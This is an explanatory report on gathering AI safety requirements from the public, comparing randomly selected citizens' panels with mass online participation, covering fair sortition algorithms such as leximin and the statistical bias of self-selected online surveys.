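# Small Random Panels or Mass Online Participation: How to Ask the Public for AI Safety Requirements

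## Why ask the public about AI safety, and what are the two ways of asking?

Public participation in AI safety means asking people outside AI companies and government departments what an AI system must do and must never do. A safety requirement is a statement of this kind in ordinary language, such as "a delivery robot must give way to people on the pavement". Developers and governments have two main ways to collect these requirements. They can choose a small group of people by lot, brief them over several days and ask for their joint recommendations, or they can put short questions to thousands or millions of people online and combine the answers. Political theorists debated the merits of consulting a few well-informed citizens or many busy ones long before anyone applied the question to AI.

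The choice matters especially to researchers who want to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, because a proof needs an exact statement of what "safe" means.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing many inputs, looking for bad behaviour and correcting what they find. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testers can miss a serious failure, and that test results hold only while the conditions of use resemble those of the test. For high-risk systems, they want a quantitative guarantee instead, either a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Three components produce this guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. The safety specification is a safety requirement in mathematical form. The verifier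 is a procedure that certifies that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

Take a self-driving car. Its world model covers the road layout, the weather, the time of day, the car's own parts and the likely behaviour of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. One line of its specification might read, purely as an illustration:

P(the car hits a pedestrian during a trip) ≤ p

where p is some small number. The verifier works out what the control software could lead to within the world model, and either certifies the limit or fails to. A full specification would contain many such rules, with an order of priority for situations in which the car cannot keep them all.

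The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Suppose engineers prove that the car keeps to its specification for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the car then keeps to its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

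This framework does not set the value of p. The same verifier can check a car against a limit of one in a thousand or one in a billion. A car that never exceeds walking pace would injure very few people but be of little use, and no theorem determines how much risk to accept for more speed. In their definition, Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and that collective deliberation should ideally determine those criteria. The definition leaves open who deliberates and how.

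Some requirements are hard to write down even when everyone agrees with them. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful, but they have no reliable way to read beliefs out of such a system. They could also substitute something measurable for harm, but a system that optimises hard for the substitute may satisfy it while still doing harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Finally, people disagree about whether some edge cases count as harm. Better mathematics may help with the first three difficulties, but for the last, somebody has to decide whose view goes into the specification.

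### Why not leave it to the experts?

One reason for asking the public is legitimacy. *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, by the political theorist Landemore, describes deliberative democracy as the view that laws have the moral authority to command obedience only to the extent that they come from a public and inclusive exchange of reasons among free and equal people. Some defenders of this view add that inclusive deliberation should also produce better laws, because it pools what different people know. For instance, a wheelchair user may know things about pavements that the designer of a delivery robot does not.

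Asking each user separately is no substitute for asking the public. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes this case about personal data, where companies rely on consent notices that few people read. One person's data often reveals something about others, and no company can get consent from everybody who walks past a camera. Similarly, the self-driving car affects pedestrians who never accepted its terms of use.

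Another reason to ask the public is specific to proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann expects AI systems to produce proofs on a much larger scale. Trust then depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to understand and audit. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA had already invited proposals for ways diverse groups could deliberate on specifications and acceptable risk.

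The main argument against asking the public is that experts know more. Even advocates of public deliberation concede this premise. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* opens by noting that citizens are often uninformed about key public issues. Their ignorance can be sensible, because a person with one voice among millions has little reason to study a complex question when the effort will not change the outcome. Political scientists call this rational ignorance.

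The usual reply is that experts should estimate how likely a harm is and what a precaution would cost, and the public should judge which risks are worth taking. This is partly right, since training in control engineering gives nobody special authority to decide how many road deaths are acceptable. But the two jobs overlap. Engineers make value judgements when they choose which hazards to model, and people who have no feeling for the difference between one in a hundred thousand and one in ten million cannot say much of use about p. The objection is therefore strong against asking people who have had no preparation, but much weaker against asking people who have had time to learn, provided that they do learn.

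### Panels, mass participation and the methods in between

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. In this report, a panel is a group of roughly 15 to 200 people chosen this way who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and "deliberative mini-publics" are all panels. Sortition goes back to ancient Athens, and governments have returned to it since the 2010s. Kyi and colleagues list the Irish panels on same-sex marriage and abortion among the best-known cases.

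The organisers of a typical panel send out invitations and draw the members from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in features such as age, gender, education and place of residence. The members receive briefings, hear evidence from experts with differing views and question them. Between these sessions they talk in small groups, where trained facilitators keep confident members from doing all the talking. At the end they draft recommendations together and usually vote on them.

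Mass online participation is any process that is open or sent to very many people online and takes little of each person's time. Participants fill in a questionnaire, write a comment, choose between two options or vote on one another's short statements. Most never talk to each other, so the organisers need an aggregation rule to combine the separate judgements into one result. The choice of rule can change that result.

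Two other methods lie between these. One is a representative survey, which questions a sample that mirrors the population. It reaches a similar mix of people to a panel but asks little of them, as an online vote does. Its answers also carry sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the whole population.

The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, adds learning to the survey. Researchers first poll a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. The participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups under trained moderators, and put questions to competing experts and politicians. Afterwards they answer the original survey questions again. Researchers usually also survey a control group that did not deliberate, to separate the effect of the weekend from that of the news. Stanford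 University counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Samples typically start at around 200 people, and one in 1996 had 466. Participants draft nothing together, so the result is a set of percentages on questions that the organisers wrote. This makes it easy to compare with an ordinary survey but leaves little room for a requirement that the organisers had not thought of.

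Public opinion before and after deliberation can differ a great deal. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering a switch from its pay-as-you-go pension system to individual private funds. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont’s Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, reports that 69 per cent of the participants in a deliberative poll supported the switch beforehand and 29 per cent afterwards. Fishkin attributes the fall to participants realising that they would carry the investment risk themselves. Fishkin invented the method and chose a striking case, and a change of mind does not prove better judgement. Still, the case shows that asking people before and after they deliberate can produce opposite majorities.

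### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that three democratic principles are hard to satisfy together: political equality (everyone's views count equally), mass participation (most of the population takes part), and deliberation (people weigh the arguments on their merits with decent information). He thinks familiar institutions that secure any two will routinely undermine the third.

A panel or a deliberative poll combines equality with deliberation. A lottery gives everyone, in principle, the same chance of selection. The few people selected get good conditions for thinking, but nearly everyone else is left out.

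Open public meetings are meant to combine deliberation with participation. But attendees are self-selected, and people willing to give up an evening for a complicated subject differ from those who stay at home. Some perspectives are therefore missing, which makes the meetings less equal and the discussion worse.

A national vote combines participation with equality, since each ballot counts the same. But voters have little incentive to learn about the issue, a problem known as rational ignorance, so the result may reflect little more than reactions to headlines. Mass online participation aims at this third combination. When it relies on volunteers, it can miss equality too, and then it secures only participation out of the three.

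The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving panels any decision-making power. She argues that when a panel's members change their minds, people outside it cannot know whether they would have changed theirs, so following the panel is blind deference. Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind, because organisers can publish the reasons that persuaded the members. He also sees no merit in preferring a less thoughtful picture of public opinion, since a government must act on some picture of it anyway. This answers part of the objection, but published reasons help only the people who read them, and most people probably will not, given rational ignorance.

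Fishkin does not think the trilemma is unavoidable. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay all voters to deliberate in local gatherings of about 500, split into groups of a dozen or so. He concedes that it would be elaborate and expensive, and suggests holding it online with automated moderators to reduce the cost. He said in 2020 that no country had tried it.

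### Cohen and Habermas on deliberation at scale

Landemore traces today's disagreement about panels to an older dispute between the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Jürgen Habermas over whether a whole society should deliberate. In 1989 Cohen described a democratic association in which equal citizens justify the terms of their common life to one another through public argument. His model was in effect a seminar or jury enlarged to the size of society, and it did not mention representatives.

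Habermas thought this unworkable and undesirable, since people need room to associate and form ideas without political procedure regulating everything they do. He proposed two tracks. On the first, parliaments, courts and public agencies deliberate under rules. Participants have an equal chance to speak, only arguments are supposed to count, and a majority vote decides the matter. On the second, people talk freely in newspapers, coffee houses and associations. This "deliberation in the wild" sets the agenda, and the first track turns it into decisions. Habermas compared the links between the two tracks to sluices. The media, political parties and the pressure of public opinion let ideas through to the institutions and filter them on the way.

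Landemore doubts that the free-running track deserves such trust. Nobody designed it to produce a fair agenda, the powerful are heard more than others, and some people are never heard at all. She reads Habermas as giving up the exchange of reasons among equals to achieve scale, which leads back to the original dilemma. She would drop the ideal of a single conversation that includes everyone and accept one of two approximations. In one, very many people work online on different parts of a question while algorithms organise the material. In the other, a long series of randomly selected panels gives more and more people a turn.

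An open online consultation resembles Habermas's second track and is good at raising worries that no engineer had listed. A panel works under first-track rules, but its members are chosen by lottery rather than elected. For AI safety requirements, Habermas's scheme would suggest using the crowd to find the problems and a smaller body to settle the wording, although the crowd's list will reflect any bias in who took part.

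### How far attention goes

A panel of 100 people who give 40 hours each provides 4,000 hours of attention, while a million people who give three minutes each online provide 50,000 hours, more than twelve times as much. Mass participation is useful for finding out how common a view is or for catching a rare concern. But each panel member has 800 times as long as each online participant, and three minutes is too short to learn anything technical, such as what a limit of one in ten million implies.

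A million people also can't all talk to one another. If each spoke for one minute in a single meeting, it would last 16,667 hours, or nearly two years without a break. Landemore puts the upper limit for real deliberation between a few dozen and a few hundred people.

Total hours are therefore a poor measure of a method. Panels and mass processes differ in whom they represent, how much participants learn, how good the discussion is, how much money and time the process takes, and how precise the result is. Precision matters more in AI safety than in most public consultations because a verifier needs defined terms and numbers.

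## How is a small panel drawn fairly from volunteers?

If everyone invited to serve on a panel accepted, the organisers could simply pick k names at random from a population of n people. Each person would have the same chance of serving, k/n, and a group that makes up a tenth of the population would on average fill a tenth of the seats. But most people decline or never reply, and those who accept differ from those who don't. The organisers therefore have to correct the imbalance when they draw the panel from the volunteers, known as the pool. Most research on fair selection concerns this step.

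### Invitations and the pool

Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 panel on how the country could reach net zero emissions, shows how much the number of people falls at each step of recruitment. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits panels, wrote to 30,000 randomly selected households, where anyone aged 16 or over could volunteer. In total, 1,727 people volunteered, or 5.8 per hundred letters, and 110 of them got a seat. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each household had two eligible people on average, so about 60,000 people could have volunteered and 2.9 per cent did. It gives 2 to 5 per cent as the usual range.

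How organisers reach random people depends on the country. French organisers dial random telephone numbers. In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so organisers have to decide which towns to include and how many invitation letters to send to each. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers algorithms for this step and tests them on data from the German Citizens' Assembly on Nutrition. One aim is to make the number of letters each town gets proportional to its size.

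Random invitations make it hard for a campaign group to fill the pool with its supporters, as it could after an open call, because most supporters will never get a letter. But recipients still decide whether to reply. To see who does, Flanigan and colleagues compared the Climate Assembly pool with a general survey of the British population. Education made the most difference, with highly educated people much more willing to join. Older, urban, male and non-white people also volunteered at higher rates. Their model starts with a baseline probability of volunteering of 8.8 per cent and multiplies it by one or less for each of a person's features. The least willing type of person in the pool had an estimated probability of 0.78 per cent, about a quarter of the average.

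### Quotas and equal chances

Organisers correct the skew with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members with a given feature. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a panel of 100 for Wisconsin. Its quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, with 30 to 36 of the 100 members holding a college degree.

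Quotas usually make equal selection probabilities impossible. Suppose a pool has 75 men and 25 women, and a panel of 20 must have ten of each. The average man's chance of selection is 10/75, or about 13 per cent, while the average woman's is 10/25, or 40 per cent. No drawing method can change these averages. With quotas on six or seven features, the effects multiply, and a volunteer whose features are all common in the pool can have very little chance of selection.

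Many political theorists regard equal chances of selection as a central advantage of choosing by lot, because no citizen then has a better claim to a seat than another. Equal chances also matter in practice, because if the procedure almost never picks people with a certain combination of features, their views will be missing from panel after panel.

Until about 2020, organisers mostly used greedy programs, which fill the panel one person at a time. At each step, the program picks at random among the volunteers whose selection seems unlikely to break a quota later. These programs usually find a valid panel, even though that is a hard computational problem, but they don't control how likely each volunteer is to be chosen.

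*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small example. A panel of three must have exactly one old member and at least one member of each sex. The pool contains two young women, one young man, one old man and one old woman. The two old volunteers compete for a single seat, and the quotas allow each a chance of 1/2, but the greedy program gives the old man 2/3 and the old woman 1/3.

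### The leximin rule

Flanigan and colleagues replaced the person-by-person method with a lottery over whole panels. Every panel in the lottery meets all the quotas, and panels may have different probabilities of being drawn. A volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them.

Many such lotteries are possible, so organisers need a rule for choosing one. The leximin rule first makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it makes the second-lowest probability as high as possible, then the third-lowest, and so on.

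For example, a panel of two might need one woman and one man, and also one young and one old member. The pool holds one young woman, one old man, three old women and three young men. The young woman can serve only with the old man, which gives one valid panel. Any of the three old women can serve with any of the three young men, which gives nine more.

Drawing one of the ten panels uniformly at random gives the young woman and the old man a 1/10 chance each, since each is on one panel. Each old woman and each young man is on three panels and has a 3/10 chance.

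For leximin, let q be the probability of the panel with the young woman and the old man. Each of these two people then has a chance of q. The other nine panels share the remaining 1 − q, so each old woman and each young man can have (1 − q)/3. The lower of these two numbers is as high as possible when they are equal:

q = (1 − q)/3, so q = 1/4

Each of the eight people then has a 1/4 chance of being selected, which is k/n for a panel of two from a pool of eight. The chances can be equal because this pool is balanced, with four women and four men, and four young people and four old. In a skewed pool, leximin can only raise the lowest chances as far as the quotas permit.

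### How column generation finds the lottery

A real pool of several hundred people has too many valid panels for a computer to list, but most of them are unnecessary. Carathéodory's theorem implies that there is a fairest lottery that uses no more panels than there are people in the pool, though finding the right panels is difficult.

Column generation builds this short list one panel at a time. The program starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the valid panel that would improve fairness most, roughly the one with the most people whose chances are still low. It adds this panel, recalculates the lottery and repeats the search. When no panel outside the list would improve the result, the lottery is provably the fairest possible.

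In the example above, the program might start with a panel of the first old woman and the first young man. The other six people then have no chance, so it adds the second old woman with the second young man, the third with the third, and finally the young woman with the old man. If each of these four panels has a 1/4 chance of being drawn, everybody has a 1/4 chance of being chosen. The program can stop there because the eight people's chances must add up to two, so the lowest can't be higher than the average of 1/4.

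### Results on ten real assemblies

Flanigan and colleagues compared leximin with the Sortition Foundation's earlier greedy program on data from ten assemblies. Six organisations in Europe and North America had run the assemblies, which used quotas on four to eight kinds of feature. Because the greedy program does not calculate probabilities, the researchers ran it 10,000 times on each pool and counted how often it selected each person. The greedy figures below are upper limits, at 99 per cent confidence, on the selection chance of the person least likely to be chosen.

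| Organiser | Pool | Panel | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance, greedy | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% | 4.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
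| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| Of By For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, the greedy program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being picked. The exception, run by the Canadian organisation MASS LBP, had quotas that ruled out few panels. Leximin gave even the least favoured volunteer between 26 and 65 per cent of the chance they would have had if everyone's chances were equal. In the median assembly, 46 per cent of the pool had a lower chance under the greedy program than the least favoured volunteer had under leximin.

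The volunteers least likely to be chosen by the greedy program were mostly those with many features that were common in the pool. Even if such people volunteer more readily, that cannot even out their overall chance of going from the population to the panel. In the median assembly, the least favoured volunteer's chance of selection from the pool was more than 100 times lower than the average. To compensate, that person would have to be 100 times as likely to volunteer as the average citizen. Since average acceptance is 2 to 5 per cent, this would require a probability above one.

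Leximin took between one second and 67 minutes to run on an ordinary laptop. Its inventors released it in an existing open-source tool and on Panelot, a website where organisers can run it without installing anything. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used it for more than 40 panels. Brett Hennig, one of the inventors, co-directs that foundation, but leximin's advantage in fairness also appears in a larger dataset. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) compared several methods on 47 selection problems. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had, on average, an 8.0 per cent chance under leximin and a 2.1 per cent chance under the greedy program.

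### Correcting for unequal willingness to join

Leximin evens out the chances of selection among volunteers, not across the whole population. Suppose 6 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another accept an invitation. If all volunteers then have the same chance of a seat, members of the first group are three times as likely to serve. Quotas for these groups remove much of this gap.

A year before the leximin paper, Flanigan and colleagues had proposed a more direct correction. Their algorithm gives each volunteer a weight of 1/q, where q is the estimated probability that such a person accepts an invitation. If the organisers invite r people out of n, the chance of going all the way from the population to the panel is approximately:

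(r/n) × q × k/(r × q) = k/n

The first factor is the chance of being invited, q is the chance of accepting, and the last factor is the chance of being picked from the pool. Since q cancels out, reluctant and eager people are equally likely to serve.

Estimating q is difficult because organisers know the features of the people who volunteer but not of those who ignore the letter. The researchers used the 2016 European Social Survey to represent the whole population, and inferred from the Climate Assembly's pool how likely each type of person was to volunteer. They then simulated the whole process on an artificial population of 60 million. Their algorithm gave everybody a chance of selection close to k/n, while chances under the greedy program ranged from less than half of k/n to 1.3 times k/n.

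Despite this result, the organisations described above adopted leximin. The correction requires good survey data and a statistical model that few members of the public could check. An error in the model could put a whole group at a disadvantage. The correction also cannot guarantee quotas as tight as organisers normally set. In the Climate Assembly data, a group could get up to five seats more or fewer than its proportional share.

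### Lotteries the public can watch

If a computer runs the lottery, people may suspect that the organisers picked the members themselves. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, therefore studied how to turn the leximin lottery into a physical one. The organisers prepare 1,000 valid panels, some of them duplicates, number them from 000 to 999, and publish an anonymised list of who is on each panel. They then draw the three digits from lottery machines in front of an audience. A volunteer who is on 47 of the 1,000 panels can see, without knowing probability theory, that their chance of being chosen is 4.7 per cent.

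The American organisation Of By For selected a panel in Michigan this way in 2020. Limiting the lottery to 1,000 equally likely panels could make it less fair, because each person's chance of selection must be a multiple of one in a thousand. But in 11 real cases, Flanigan and colleagues found lists of panels that kept everyone's leximin probability almost unchanged. Spectators can check the draw and count the panels, but they still have to trust that the pool and its recorded features are genuine.

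### False answers

Volunteers report their own characteristics, and some may lie to improve their chances of selection. Suppose the quotas require three members without educational qualifications, and a graduate falsely claims to have none. If only two other volunteers say they have none, the graduate is certain of a seat.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that leximin is especially vulnerable to volunteers who lie about their features. It raises low selection chances without limiting how high others become, so a person who guesses which features are scarce and claims to have them can guarantee being selected. The opposite rule, minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible. This gives liars the least to gain, but it often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

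Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise that they call Goldilocks. It picks the lottery with the smallest value of:

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

The number γ sets the weight of low chances relative to high ones, and the researchers mostly set it to 1. In the example with eight volunteers, the leximin lottery scores 1 + 1 = 2, the best possible value. Drawing one of the ten panels uniformly scores 1.2 + 2.5 = 3.7.

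In most of the real pools they examined, Goldilocks nearly matched leximin on the lowest chance of selection and minimax on the highest. They also proved that if c people in a pool of n coordinate their false answers, and every type of person in the pool is reasonably numerous, none of the c can raise their own chance by more than roughly √c/n. A larger pool therefore reduces what a group of a given size can gain by lying.

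No selection rule can help when the quotas cannot be filled without one particular person. De Azevedo and Gölz found that the highest selection probability in the median pool was 100 per cent under every method they tried, including Goldilocks. Organisers can reduce the problem by inviting more people or widening quotas that hardly anyone in the pool can fill.

### Drawing uniformly from all valid panels

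Two lotteries can give everyone the same selection probabilities and still produce very different panels. In the example, column generation found a lottery over only four panels, in which the first old woman always serves with the first young man. Another lottery gives the panel of the young woman and the old man a probability of 1/4 and each of the other nine panels 1/12. Everyone still has a 1/4 chance of selection, but any old woman can now serve with any young man. The two lotteries rank equally under the leximin rule.

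de Azevedo and Gölz object that the choice between such lotteries should not depend on details of the software. Their alternative, MaxEntropy, draws uniformly from all valid panels, which makes the result as random as the quotas allow. It is also easy to explain. In effect, the organisers draw k volunteers at random, check the quotas, and start again until they get a valid panel. The actual program reaches the same result much faster by counting panels instead of waiting for a lucky draw.

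MaxEntropy's drawback is that it can give some volunteers a low chance of selection, such as the young woman in the worked example, whose chance is only 1/10. Across the 47 selection problems, the lowest chance averaged 3.4 per cent under MaxEntropy, compared with 8.0 per cent under leximin. But MaxEntropy's panels contained more distinct combinations of features, and de Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, it limits the gains from false answers as well as any method can. MaxEntropy is less suited to public lotteries. With a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, de Azevedo and Gölz's guarantee still allows a person's chance to be off by 2.5 percentage points, which is half of a 5 per cent chance.

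A second version, FairMaxEntropy, takes the selection probabilities from leximin or Goldilocks and spreads them over as many different panels as possible. In the example, it would choose the lottery with ten panels. In tests, it kept nearly all of MaxEntropy's variety while aiming for leximin's fairer chances. It looks like the best available option, but it takes a lot of computing. MaxEntropy drew a panel within the time limit in 78 of 86 real selection problems, while FairMaxEntropy could work with leximin's probabilities in only 48. As of April 2026, the researchers had published their code and were planning to add MaxEntropy to Panelot.

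### Replacing members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos and colleagues studied 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada, and found that young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. Some of these groups are also hard to recruit, so dropouts can leave them underrepresented even if the draw met its quotas.

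Organisers usually choose alternates. Some select a whole second panel and pay its members to attend the first day, while others add extra seats for groups in which they expect dropouts. They have to choose the alternates before they know who will be missing.

Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each panel member is to drop out. They then simulate many possible sets of absentees and look for the group of alternates that would best restore the quotas on average. The method considers combinations of features, so one alternate might replace either a missing young member or a missing member without a degree. On real data, it kept panels closer to the quotas than the organisers' usual approaches and needed fewer alternates. It works better when it measures how far a panel is from its quotas than when it only checks whether the panel meets them all, because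 small errors in the dropout estimates can then do less damage.

The method assumes that members drop out independently of one another, which would not hold in a snowstorm or a train strike. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, also point out that it ignores equal chances, since it picks the best alternates and often makes particular people certain to be selected. Their algorithm chooses a panel that can withstand dropouts, including many at once, and keeps everyone's chance of selection within limits that the organisers set. Narrower limits make the panel less representative after dropouts, at a roughly steady rate. They also found that preparing for the worst case when the estimates are good tends to do more harm than preparing too little when the estimates are poor.

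### Features and attitudes without a quota

All these methods can balance a panel only on the features that the organisers have recorded. A panel could match the population in age, gender, education and region and still consist mostly of people who are unusually interested in politics, or unusually worried or hopeful about AI. This would be a serious flaw in a panel on AI safety requirements, because a person's general view of AI probably affects how much risk they will accept from it.

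Even combinations of the named features can be over- or underrepresented. Quotas on women and on young people do not guarantee the right number of young women. For one assembly, Flanigan and colleagues found that the expected panel share of some pairs of features differed from their population share by more than 15 percentage points, under both leximin and the greedy program.

de Azevedo and Gölz tested what happens to a feature that has no quota at all. They took real selection problems, removed the quotas for one feature, such as age, and calculated how likely the resulting panel was to meet them anyway. For many features the answer under leximin with column generation was exactly zero, because none of the few panels in its lottery had the right mix. FairMaxEntropy did better with the same target probabilities. Spreading the lottery over more panels therefore prevents some accidental exclusions,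 but it cannot add people who are missing from the pool.

Climate Assembly UK attracted very few volunteers who were unconcerned about climate change. The Sortition Foundation asked volunteers how concerned they were and used the answers as one criterion for selecting the panel. People who were "not at all concerned" made up enough of the population to fill 6.5 of the 110 seats, but Flanigan and colleagues report that only four were in the pool of volunteers. If they were as common among the 60,000 people invited as in the population, about 3,500 received an invitation and roughly one in 900 accepted, compared with one in 35 of everyone invited. If the draw had given every volunteer the same chance, about three in four possible panels would have had no member who was "not at all concerned".

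The objection is clearly right here, at least for one attitude and one subject. Asking about concern revealed a gap that the demographic questions could have hidden, but did not close it, since even a panel with all four people would have fallen short. The researchers conclude that the organisers should have invited far more people, and their simulations that included climate concern assumed 600,000 invitees instead of 60,000.

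Organisers of an AI panel could ask a similar question on the registration form, worded exactly as in a national survey so that they know how the population answers. The question would have to identify people with no strong feelings about AI as well as the worried and the hopeful. If the worried and the hopeful both volunteer eagerly, the average opinion in the pool may look normal while the indifferent majority is missing. But every extra quota makes selection chances less equal. Quotas on attitudes also make it more important to protect against false answers, because a campaigner who wants a seat can easily claim to have no opinion on AI but can hardly pretend to be 20 years younger.

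Interest in politics is harder to deal with, because it may be why people accept the invitation. Suppose a fifth of the population is very interested in politics and accepts 10 per cent of invitations, while everyone else accepts 1 per cent. Overall acceptance is then 2.8 per cent, close to the figure for the Climate Assembly, and 71 per cent of the pool is very interested in politics. If interest is spread evenly across ages, sexes and regions, quotas on those features leave this percentage almost unchanged. The correction for unequal willingness does not help either, because it assumes that willingness depends only on the recorded features.

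A quota on political interest would bring the percentage down. But someone who says they have little interest in politics and still volunteers for several weekends of policy discussion probably differs from someone who threw the letter away.

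## Who answers when everyone is invited?

The organisers of a panel know whom they invited and can work out roughly who declined. An open online process has no invitation list, so its organisers see only the people who took part. This exposes it to three problems that attracting more answers does not fix. The first is self-selection, where some kinds of people never take part. The second is participation inequality, where a few participants may produce most of the contributions. The third is that some participants may be fake, or may be one person with many accounts.

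### The error of a self-selected average

Suppose the organisers want to know what share of the population would let delivery robots use the pavement, and they take the share among the answers they receive. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that the error of such an average is exactly:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5 when people divide evenly and smaller when most people agree. The correlation between answering and opinion, ρ, is zero when supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer, and positive when supporters are more likely to answer.

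To prove the formula, let R be 1 for people who answered and 0 for those who didn't, and let G be 1 for people who support the rule and 0 for those who don't. The average among the answers is the mean of R × G divided by the mean of R. Subtracting the population's mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by the mean of R. The covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, since √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing this by f, the mean of R, gives the formula. It holds however people came to answer, provided they answered truthfully.

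Suppose a population of 100 million is evenly divided and a website collects a million answers, so f is 0.01. If 1.05 per cent of supporters and 0.95 per cent of opponents answer, ρ is about 0.005. The website gets 525,000 answers in favour and 475,000 against, and overstates support by 2.5 percentage points. In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone selected answers. Its typical error is 0.5/√n, or 2.5 points when n is 400. The million answers are therefore about as accurate as 400 random ones. The table repeats the calculation for larger differences in willingness to answer.

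| Supporters who answer | Opponents who answer | Correlation | Support among a million answers (true value 50%) | Equally accurate random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05% | 0.95% | 0.005 | 52.5% | 400 |
| 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.01 | 55% | 100 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 75% | 4 |

An analyst who mistook the million answers for a random sample would report a margin of error of ±0.1 points. With a correlation of 0.005, the estimate is off by 25 times that margin. As the number of answers grows, the stated margin shrinks around a wrong estimate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

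The correlation of 0.005 is realistic. Meng estimated one of about that size from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a blog post on this result, describes the gap in the probability of answering as only 0.001. That understates the gap, because when one person in a hundred answers, a difference of 0.001 makes one side about a tenth more likely to answer than the other. AI enthusiasts could easily differ from everyone else by more than that. The Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million answers about dilemmas for self-driving cars, also relied on people who chose to visit it.

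The error shrinks when a larger share of the population answers, however many people that is. If one million people out of two million answered, a correlation of 0.005 would cause an error of a quarter of a percentage point. But even a very large share doesn't protect against a stronger correlation. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, answers from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than a random sample of 400.

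A true random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, meaning that 19 out of 20 such samples land within 10 points of the truth. The million answers measure opinion more accurately than such a sample if the correlation is 0.005, equally accurately if it is 0.01, and far less accurately if it is 0.05.

A panel of 100 is not quite such a sample. Its members are volunteers, so Meng's formula applies to them too, and quotas correct only for recorded features. But when opinion varies with those features, quotas make the panel a little more accurate than a purely random draw. Members also influence one another during discussion, so their final votes are not independent. A 58 to 42 vote is therefore weak evidence of what most of the public thinks, and organisers who need a reliable percentage should also run a larger survey.

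### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the answers alone, because the answers contain no information about people who did not respond. They also need the true population value from another source, such as an election result. For COVID-19 vaccination, they could use the US health authorities' count of doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys' estimates of how many adults had received at least one dose with the official count.

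| Survey | Answers | How it reached people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to randomly selected households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | A standing group recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

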